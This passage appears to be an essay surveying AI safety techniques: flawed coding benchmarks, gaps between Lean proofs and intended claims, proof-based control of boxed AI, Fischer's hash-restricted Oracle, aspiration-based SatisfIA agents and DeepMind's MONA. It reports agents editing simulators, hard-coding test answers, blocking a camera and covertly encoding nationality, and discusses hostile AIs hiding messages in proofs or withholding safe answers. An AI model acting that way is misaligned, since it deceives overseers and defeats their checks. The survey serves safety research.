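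OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, then audited it too and withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken. Human reviewers gave "low-coverage tests", which let incomplete fixes pass, as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks. Tasks with this problem are the dangerous ones for a developer who plans to optimize without limit. Specialists built both benchmarks with some care, and the tests an ordinary company writes for its own software are unlikely to be better.

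Simulators have the same weakness on a larger scale. The hypothetical grid agent from the beginning passed its tests by editing the simulator, which a developer could prevent by locking the files. But a locked simulator can still be wrong about the grid. If it treats failures at different substations as independent, it won't penalize a plan for making the substations all fail together, and an optimizer may well choose such a plan if it costs less.

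A learned judge can catch nearly all cheats. In one of Vaid's experiments, an AI reviewer read each program and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. But if every new cheat had the same chance of approval, an agent that submitted 500 different ones would get at least one through about 95% of the time. Catching cheats also didn't stop them from spreading. Of 172 agents that saw a cheat in the shared record, where it was nearly always marked as rejected, 59 went on to cheat.

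### A proof guarantees only what it states

Even a flawless checker establishes only the formal statement, which may not match what anyone meant. This mismatch is often called the specification gap.

Buzzard gives a small example. Someone first stating Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean might write that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. This is false because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, but Lean accepts the statement without an error. The mistake would do little harm, since nobody could prove the statement.

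A statement that is too easy is more dangerous. *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Karazoupis, 2026) gives a deliberately misleading version of Goldbach's conjecture, which holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. When Lean subtracts natural numbers, it returns zero whenever the true result would be negative. The misleading version requires only that the sum of two primes minus the target equals zero in Lean, so 3 + 3 satisfies it for 20 and every larger even number. All six kernels correctly accepted the proof, because the statement as written is true. Karazoupis checked 999,998 targets, and the pair added up to the target only for 6.

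Anyone who knows Lean could spot that trick in a few lines. Checking other statements takes far more reading. Buzzard reports that a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture needed over 10,000 lines of definitions on top of Mathlib. An AI-generated proof of the classification of finite simple groups has about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions, and he had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate ones. The statement of the Riemann hypothesis was unusually easy to check because its definition was short and already in Mathlib.

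People can also misread what a proof covers. OpenAI attached Lean code to 290 of the results it released in October 2026, and in around 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but readers can easily take "checked in Lean" to cover the whole paper. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows a related problem with a result on the equations of fluid flow, where OpenAI's Lean proof doesn't correspond to its written one. The theorem is still true if the formal statement is right, but the check doesn't support the written argument, which is what people would learn from.

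Outside mathematics the gap is much wider. A company could ask for grid software with a proof that it never sends more current through a line than the line can carry. The proof might assume that the sensors are accurate. It would not rule out the software cutting the current too readily and leaving a hospital without power, or a hidden command that lets an outsider take control. The company could add a clause to the specification for each omission, but it would have to think of all of them, which is the problem that mild optimization was supposed to avoid. The specification is also a proxy, so Marklund and colleagues' argument applies to it too.

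A one-line specification suffices for the Riemann hypothesis because mathematicians only check and read the output, so its other properties hardly matter. They matter much more for software that runs a power grid. Strong optimization is safe in mathematics partly because the verifier is strict, but also because the output has so few ways to affect anything.

### Proposals to widen what can be checked

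Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued in 2023 that proofs could nevertheless be the basis for controlling very powerful AI. In their proposal, people write the safety requirements and the AI produces a system together with a proof that it meets them. Nobody has to trust the AI or understand its reasoning, because even a superintelligence can't prove something false. They would extend this to hardware, with chips that run code only if it comes with the required proof.

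Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) created the Safeguarded AI program to develop a similar idea for physical systems. Experts, with help from AI, would write a mathematical model of a domain, such as an electricity grid, and a specification of what counts as safe. An AI would then propose a plan for running the grid, along with a certificate that bounds the risk of breaking the specification. A simple checker would verify the certificate before anyone used the plan.

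Such a certificate can be no better than the model behind it. If it bounds the risk at one in a million but there is a 1% chance that the model omits something important, the real risk could be close to 1%. The approach still has an advantage over ordinary testing because people can publish, debate and correct an explicit model. It would also combine well with mild optimization, since an agent could quantilize among the plans that pass and so wouldn't necessarily optimize hard enough to find a flaw in the model.

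Software is a more promising domain than physical systems, because a program's behavior is already a mathematical object. In 2025, Bursuc, Tegmark and colleagues gave language models formal specifications and asked for programs with proofs. The models succeeded on 27% of the problems in Lean, 44% in a verification system for Rust and 82% in Dafny, a language designed to automate much of the proving. Models have improved a lot since then, and con-leche is verified software far larger than those problems required. The models were also given finished specifications, so the results don't show whether a model or a person could have written the right ones.

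Most of what people want from everyday software remains unproved. Leangineering's *I built the RealWorld app in Lean 4* (2026) describes a complete blogging website written in Lean. Lean checks the proofs of a few properties at every build, and the rest relies on ordinary test suites. The builder calls the app partly correct by construction and "somewhat" ready for production.

Interactive proofs would let people check some claims without reading a proof, which makes them attractive for an AI kept isolated, or "boxed". Suppose the AI claims that two large network diagrams are different, meaning that no renaming of the points turns one into the other. The operator secretly flips a coin to choose a diagram, scrambles the names of its points and asks the AI which diagram the scrambled copy came from. If the two are different, a sufficiently capable AI can always tell. If they are the same apart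 from the names, the copy contains no clue, and the AI can only guess. The chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is about one in a million.

This protocol also suits a boxed AI because the operator already knows every correct answer, so the correct answers can't contain a hidden message, and a wrong answer ends the test. In 1990 Adi Shamir proved that interactive proofs exist for every question that a computer could settle with a moderate amount of memory, however long it took. But these questions must still be stated precisely, so no protocol of this kind can establish that a plan for the power grid is a good idea.

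### What the verifier doesn't control

Bob's complaint about usefulness was that finding the right theorem is the hard part. Alice finally suggests letting the AI propose theorems too, but Bob worries that it would slip some deadly trick into the framework it proposed. His worry applies to any system that chooses its own goals and gets a verifier's approval for meeting them. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between checkable and open-ended tasks, which also suggests that choosing good questions will stay difficult for longer than answering them.

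Con-leche is a partial counterexample. People had a practical reason to want a specific theorem, that a checker never accepts a proof of a false statement. Work toward a verified checker had been going on for years when Breitner began experimenting with Claude on July 30, 2026. He abandoned his first design after some weeks because it was too slow, but kept one useful component. By mid-October con-leche was part of Lean, and in November it checked the Riemann proof. Strong optimization on a checkable goal had produced a better safety tool within months. But Breitner himself chose the goal, decided to abandon the first design and supervised the work, which fits Bob's view of where the difficulty lies. A proof checker is also one contribution among many rather than a pivotal act.

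Another objection is that an output can carry more than its proof. A proof has many equally valid forms, and the AI picks one. If the AI could choose between two wordings for each line of the 17-million-line proof, it could hide two megabytes of text in the file. The code can also do things other than prove theorems. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, he first put it in a sandbox, because AI-generated code could in theory delete all his files.

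Alice's one-bit verdict closes nearly all of this channel, and a ratio cap bounds the remaining risk. A hostile AI that has found a proof can only hand it over or withhold it. Compared with an AI that decides by coin flip, it can make any given human reaction at most twice as likely, as with a quantilizer with q = 0.5. With 40 theorems, it can choose which of them to prove, and the cap rises from two to about a trillion. If people read the full text of a proof, there is no meaningful cap. Operators can narrow the channel by having a second program rewrite each proof in a standard form, or by choosing at random among several valid proofs.

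If the channel is narrow enough, checked results could make a mild optimizer far more useful. Suppose engineers would invent a certain control algorithm once in a trillion tries, but would adopt it half the time if given it with a proof that it works. A quantilizer based on engineers who have seen the algorithm can propose it almost every time at q = 0.5. The limit on optimization doesn't apply to the proof search that found the algorithm, and the agent treats the result as a fact about the world. The guarantee is then relative to engineers who have read the algorithm, so it doesn't protect against harmful properties that the proof doesn't cover and the engineers don't notice.

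The proposal also assumes that a developer can optimize strongly on some tasks and mildly on others. In practice the same model usually does both kinds of work, and training it on checkable tasks also changes how it behaves on the rest. Thaman found a cheating rate of 13.9% in DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning, and 0.6% in a related DeepSeek model. Vaid cites several studies in which models that learned to cheat during training later cheated on unrelated tasks.

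Abilities, like habits, can carry over from one task to another. Constructing an intricate formal proof takes skills close to those needed to find flaws in software, and de Moura reports that AI agents have become very effective at finding flaws in Lean's kernel. Moonshot likewise found that its model had become better at hacking without anyone intending it. A developer who trains a model without limit on proofs may therefore also make it better at defeating verifiers.

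Keeping tasks separate seems to reduce cheating. In one of Vaid's experiments, agents went on to a second problem without leaving the conversation. The cheating rate on that problem was 70% among those that had earlier seen a cheat marked as accepted, and 32% among those whose record had been empty at the start. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the rate was 39%. The experiment involved no training, so it shows only that habits picked up from context are easy to leave behind, whereas habits in a model's weights would stay. A cautious developer would train one model for proofs, let only checked results out of it, and use a different model, without that training, for everything else. The developer would have to pay for two models and resist using the more capable one for ordinary tasks.

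## Limiting the target, the horizon or the choice among answers

When a verifier accepts many outputs, an untrusted AI can choose among them and may pick one that serves its own purpose. In *How to safely use an optimizer*, Simon Fischer (2024) proposes removing most of that choice. Other researchers have proposed agents that aim for a set target or that don't plan ahead for reward. Like Fischer's method, these designs restrict something other than the AI's divergence from a base.

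### Leaving the optimizer little choice

Fischer imagines an Oracle, a powerful AI that finds excellent solutions to any problem stated as a score but may have hidden goals. Suppose 10³⁰ possible programs would be good enough for an operator's purpose, and 10¹⁰ of them would also serve the Oracle's own ends. If the operator simply asks for a good program, the Oracle can supply a dangerous one. Fischer's procedure is meant to prevent this:

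1. The operator decides what counts as good enough and writes a test for it.
2. The operator picks a number m that is much larger than the number of dangerous satisfactory answers but smaller than the number of satisfactory answers. In this example, 10²⁰ would do.
3. The operator draws a random hash function, a rule that assigns every possible answer a number from 0 to m − 1, much like a lottery.
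4. The Oracle must find an answer that passes the test and has the number 0.
5. The operator checks both conditions.

About one answer in m has the number 0, so the chance that any dangerous answer qualifies is at most 10¹⁰/10²⁰, or one in ten billion. About ten billion satisfactory answers should still qualify, and Fischer proves that the chance that none do is below one in ten billion. Even an all-powerful Oracle would then almost certainly have no dangerous answer it could give.

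A larger m gives more protection. If m is about as large as the number of satisfactory answers, only about one of them qualifies, and the operator in effect gets a random satisfactory answer. Fischer notes that this approximates a quantilizer whose base distribution gives every possible answer the same probability, and he describes a weighted version for other base distributions. The Oracle does the searching, so the operator doesn't have to draw about 1/q samples.

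But the extra condition makes the search harder, and a blind search would take m times as long. Fischer suggests that a smaller m could be enough for an Oracle of limited ability, if it made dangerous answers too hard for the Oracle to find, even though they would still be possible. One commenter worried that developers might need to train a stronger system to meet the extra condition, when they would otherwise want the weakest one that can do the job.

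The operator also has to count trivial variations as separate answers. If each program can include a 100-bit comment, every dangerous program has about 10³⁰ versions. With m at 10²⁰, about ten billion versions of each would qualify. The operator would need a much larger m or a rule that forces programs into a standard form.

Choosing m is the hardest part. Fischer suggests estimating the number of satisfactory answers from similar problems with known solutions. He expects a wide margin for error because a plan for taking over the world is so hard to devise. But if the Oracle returns nothing, the operator will be tempted to lower m, and a deceptive Oracle could withhold safe answers until a dangerous one qualifies. Comparing several Oracles might expose this unless they all adopt the same strategy.

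### Whether dangerous answers are rare

The method depends on dangerous answers being a tiny share of the satisfactory ones. In the discussion of the post, the writer Gwern argued that the reverse is true in security, because a system is insecure unless somebody works to secure it. In Gwern's example, an Oracle writes a plan for curing cancer that involves several databases. The operator studies dozens of versions of the plan and finds nothing suspicious, but none of them includes changing the databases' default passwords. Within a day, outsiders have copied the Oracle from a backup and removed its safety training. The Oracle left out the passwords because they had nothing to do with curing cancer, not because it was plotting anything.

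Fischer replied that removing deliberate sabotage would still be extremely useful, since the operator would then face only accidents and human hackers, not a superintelligent adversary. An operator could prevent this particular leak by keeping the Oracle offline and carrying out the plan on other machines. Gwern answered that people had been expected to be similarly cautious with language models, but had already connected them to the internet.

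Gwern also argued that a single bit of hostile choice could be enough to cause harm. In Gwern's example, two databases are equally suitable but one is notoriously insecure, and an Oracle that can make one unnoticed choice will pick the insecure one every time. Another commenter replied, and Fischer agreed, that the method doesn't let the Oracle choose which bit to control. When two answers qualify, the Oracle can pick either complete plan, but it can't change only the database in a plan.

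The reply is correct, but it doesn't help much when unsafe plans are common. If half of all satisfactory plans use the insecure database, a random plan is unsafe 50% of the time. An Oracle with two qualifying plans can supply an unsafe one 75% of the time, and one with seven can do so 99% of the time. Most of the risk in the two-plan case is therefore present even when the plan is random. The method mainly protects against rare, carefully designed traps, such as a back door that exploits a compiler bug.

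Another commenter doubted that dangerous answers would be rare for anything close to a pivotal act, since most such acts involve technology that could easily take over the world. The commenter did think the method looked very useful for less ambitious tasks. Fischer similarly says the operator should ask only for things that most satisfactory answers achieve without dangerous power-seeking, and he considers this a limitation of all soft optimization. In the terms used earlier, the probability of catastrophe given success must already be low.

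Fischer also concedes that his method doesn't solve global coordination. The method might help if developers cooperated, or if the first developer with a superintelligent system had enough of a lead to be very careful. He calls it a measure of last resort and would prefer that nobody build such an Oracle.

### Aiming at a target

Fischer also co-authored work on aspiration-based agents, which Jobst Heitzig and colleagues are developing in the SatisfIA project. The user gives such an agent a target for some measurable quantity, and the agent acts so that the expected total equals the target. This differs from a target of at least a certain amount, which a maximizer would also meet.

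The obvious way to hit a target average is to randomize between extremes, which is dangerous. An agent asked to restore the global temperature to its pre-industrial level could toss a weighted coin and cause either an ice age or a runaway greenhouse effect, which would give the right temperature only on average. SatisfIA's algorithm is designed to avoid such extremes by using intermediate actions.

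The project illustrates it with an agent that shops for apples. The agent can walk to the market and be sure of arriving, take public transportation and have a two-thirds chance of arriving before closing time, or stay home. At the market it buys one or two packs of three apples. The algorithm has three steps:

1. The agent works backward from the end to find the lowest and highest average that each action allows. Walking allows 3 to 6 apples, public transportation 2 to 4, and staying home 0.
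2. It looks for an action whose range includes the target. If it considers one that would overshoot, it pairs that action with one that would undershoot and randomizes between them. With a target of one apple, for example, it could walk a third of the time, buying one pack, and otherwise stay home.
3. When it sees the result, it moves the target to the same relative position in the new range.

Suppose the target is three apples and the agent takes public transportation, which gets it to the market two-thirds of the time. The trip then yields an average of 2 apples if the agent would buy one pack of three, and 4 if it would buy two. The target is halfway between 2 and 4, so if the agent reaches the market, its new target is 4.5, halfway between 3 and 6. It then buys one or two packs with equal probability, which gives an average of three apples once failed trips are counted. SatisfIA proves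 that this procedure meets any achievable target in expectation, provided the agent's model of the world predicts correctly.

The agent could also have walked and bought one pack, which always gives exactly three apples. Taking public transportation gives zero, three or six apples, each with probability one third. Both plans meet the target, so the agent can use other criteria to choose between them, such as low variability or a small impact on its surroundings. A maximizer usually has only one best plan, so it can't use other criteria in this way.

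The agent has less freedom as the target rises. To average six apples, it has to walk and buy two packs every time, which is what a maximizer would do. An aspiration-based agent can therefore match a maximizer's capability only by giving up the flexibility that was supposed to make it safer. Competing developers could raise their targets step by step, just as they could lower q.

### Several targets at once

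A single exact target is awkward for most jobs. An agent told to average five power outages a year would have to allow some that it could have prevented. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) lets the user specify a range of acceptable averages for several quantities together. For example, the user can ask for a total of ten apples and oranges at no more than one euro each.

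With two quantities, the agent first finds three reference plans whose average results form a triangle that overlaps the acceptable range. At each step, it picks one action by any criterion it likes, such as safety, and finds corrective actions that would move the averages toward each corner of the triangle. It then randomizes among these actions, giving the freely chosen one the highest probability that keeps the averages acceptable.

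Preparation time grows in proportion to the number of possible transitions between situations. Quantilizing over complete plans can be far slower, because the number of plans grows exponentially with the number of situations. Dima and colleagues couldn't prove how long it takes to find the reference plans, but in tests on random environments the number of attempts seemed to grow only in proportion to the number of quantities. With a single quantity, the reference plans are those that minimize and maximize it, so the agent has to work out how to maximize it even though it may never do so.

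The user can also set limits on probabilities, such as at least a 95% chance of finishing a repair and at most a one-in-a-million chance of a blackout. These limits cover only harms that the user has named and that the agent's model predicts correctly. A quantilizer's guarantee looks weaker, but it also covers harms that nobody has thought of, as long as they are rare under the base.

For harms that nobody has specified, Dima and colleagues rely on general safety criteria. One is how unpredictable the agent could make its environment if it malfunctioned or tried to. Another is the KL divergence of its policy from a default policy, which might be learned by observing people. They advise against minimizing any of these criteria outright, since that would bring back the problems of maximizing. Instead, they suggest making safer actions more likely.

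One critic of the project argued that the real problem is conflicting goals rather than maximization. An AI that wants only a few trillion paperclips may still expect people to shut it down, and getting rid of them may be the surest way to reach its target. A member of the project agreed that the design isn't enough for safety, and thought that an AI should refuse tasks that conflict with other people's goals and that a human jury might have to approve the plans of the most powerful systems. The project is also studying ways to favor plans that give the agent little power. These measures would address the objection if they worked, but safety would then depend on them as well as on the modest target.

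### Leaving the long view to an overseer

Myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA), a method from Google DeepMind (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), uses human judgment during training. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards an action for everything that follows from it, so an agent can learn to take a harmless-looking step now because it makes a reward easier to get later. MONA instead rewards each step with the immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be. Later rewards don't count, so the agent gains nothing by setting up a trick that would earn them.

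The researchers compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments, giving both methods the same feedback.

In the first, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned a reward for tests that were valid and correct, even if they covered very little. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were too easy. It got a high reward, but its code did badly on separate tests that the researchers had kept back. The MONA model got a lower reward and wrote better code. (The researchers had prompted the model to program badly at first, because it was otherwise too good to improve much.)

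In the second environment, the model summarized a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then approved or rejected the loan using only the summary. In the constructed data, nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow did so 70% of the time. The ordinary model scored almost perfectly because it had learned to hide nationality in its tone, describing the same finances more favorably for a Welsh applicant than for an English one. MONA reached about 70%, roughly the best possible without nationality, and changing an applicant's nationality didn't affect its performance.

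The third environment was a small grid in which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the task when it detects this. The ordinary agent learned to block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole, whereas the MONA agent pushed in only one. When the researchers let the agent optimize over more steps, it became more likely to block the camera. Longer horizons also helped the agent do the task when the overseer's estimates were poor, so developers can trade some safety for performance by lengthening the horizon.

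### What an overseer can't foresee

Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA can improve on imitation. If the overseer rates each action by how well a human expert would do after it, an agent that always takes the action with the highest total of rating and immediate reward does at least as well as the expert from every position. MONA therefore has no ratio cap. If the overseer could recognize the right choice at each step, the agent would succeed every time at the 40-step plan that engineers complete once in a trillion tries.

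MONA would have much more trouble with AlphaGo's Move 37. The researchers say such a move would be difficult or impossible to achieve with their method, because its value surprised human experts. If an overseer took the move for a mistake, training would teach the agent to avoid it. A quantilizer could play it at q = 0.0001, as described earlier, because it excludes actions based on how rarely people take them, whether or not an overseer sees the point.

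Farquhar and colleagues consider the second restriction more relevant to safety. They object that KL divergence from a starting policy isn't directly related to how dangerous an action is or how hard it is to supervise. Developers also can't easily tune a KL penalty when they can't detect the failures it should prevent. MONA has a similar difficulty with step size, which must be small enough that no single step can do unacceptable harm.

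MONA also does not stop an agent from cheating within one step, because the agent still has a reason to make each step look good to the overseer. In the programming environment, some models wrote code that recognized each test and returned the expected answer. MONA does not rule out longer schemes either, since the steps that look best to people might happen to lead to one.

The overseer must also judge actions without seeing their results. When the researchers replaced the overseer's judgment with the results a fixed copy of the model got by finishing the loan task, hidden references to nationality returned. Having to judge without results is a serious restriction for research or business, where people often find out whether an idea is good by trying it.

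*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) examined whether a learned overseer could replace the perfect one in the grid environment. In the original results, an ordinary agent blocked the camera and cheated 91.5% of the time, while a MONA agent never did and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time. Heath confirmed these results from the published data without repeating the full training. Heath then trained simple classifiers to predict intended and cheating behavior and used the difference between their predictions as approval. The best agent still never cheated, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time.

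That result is weak evidence about learned overseers in general. Heath trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and mostly ran each setting once. An agent that fails at nearly everything has few chances to cheat. With more training, it might learn the task, learn to cheat, or both.

### Who would pay

The designs ask a developer to trust different things, and they give up different abilities.

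| Design | What the developer must trust | Lost ability | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fischer's method | The test, the choice of m and the rarity of dangerous answers | Tasks with few good answers or many dangerous ones | The operator pays for a harder search on every question |
| Aspiration-based agents | The world model, the measured quantities and the safety criteria | Results above the target | The developer builds a separate planner, and the user accepts less than the maximum |
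| MONA | The overseer's judgment of each step | Strategies whose value the overseer can't foresee | The developer pays for supervision and gets a lower measured reward |

Aspiration-based agents might require the biggest change to how companies build AI. SatisfIA assumes that people must write the decision algorithm explicitly and keep it separate from the agent's knowledge of the world. This rules out using one large neural network for everything, as most current agents do. Dima and colleagues think reinforcement learning could approximate their calculations, and early experiments with a single quantity were encouraging. The published guarantees still assume a finite, fully observable world in which no situation recurs.

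MONA would fit existing training methods much better. Training a chatbot on people's ratings of single replies already resembles MONA, so the added cost arises mainly when agents work through many steps. In the discussion of Farquhar, Lindner and Shah's post on *MONA*, one reader imagined AI judges writing 10,000 tokens of debate about every 10-token action, a thousand times as much text as the agent produces. Rohin Shah replied that each step could contain about a hundred such actions, which would cut the ratio to ten, and that a weak agent wouldn't need a debate at all. The developer would pay this cost during training, not each time a customer used the agent.

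The lower reward isn't always worse for customers. In the programming environment, customers would have received better code from the model with the lower reward. In the loan environment, the lender would give up about 30 percentage points of accuracy so that applicants were not judged by nationality. A company that gives up accuracy for other people's benefit has the same reason to abandon MONA as to loosen a KL limit.

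Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because they thought the risks were still limited and developers could usually detect and fix reward hacking. When the same reader asked why companies weren't already using MONA, Shah declined to speculate about them but noted that it often lowers the observed reward and that there was little serious reward hacking at the time. The second reason is weaker now, because frontier agents take planted shortcuts in over half of their runs on *BAITBENCH*. However, MONA would help only with cheating that takes several steps.

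Farquhar hopes a coalition will support a "satisficing design" if people are confident they can still have the nice things they want. To build that confidence, researchers would need to show that MONA stays competitive on long, realistic tasks, rather than ones picked because they are easy to cheat on. Shah said the core team had moved on to other work and invited others to run those tests.
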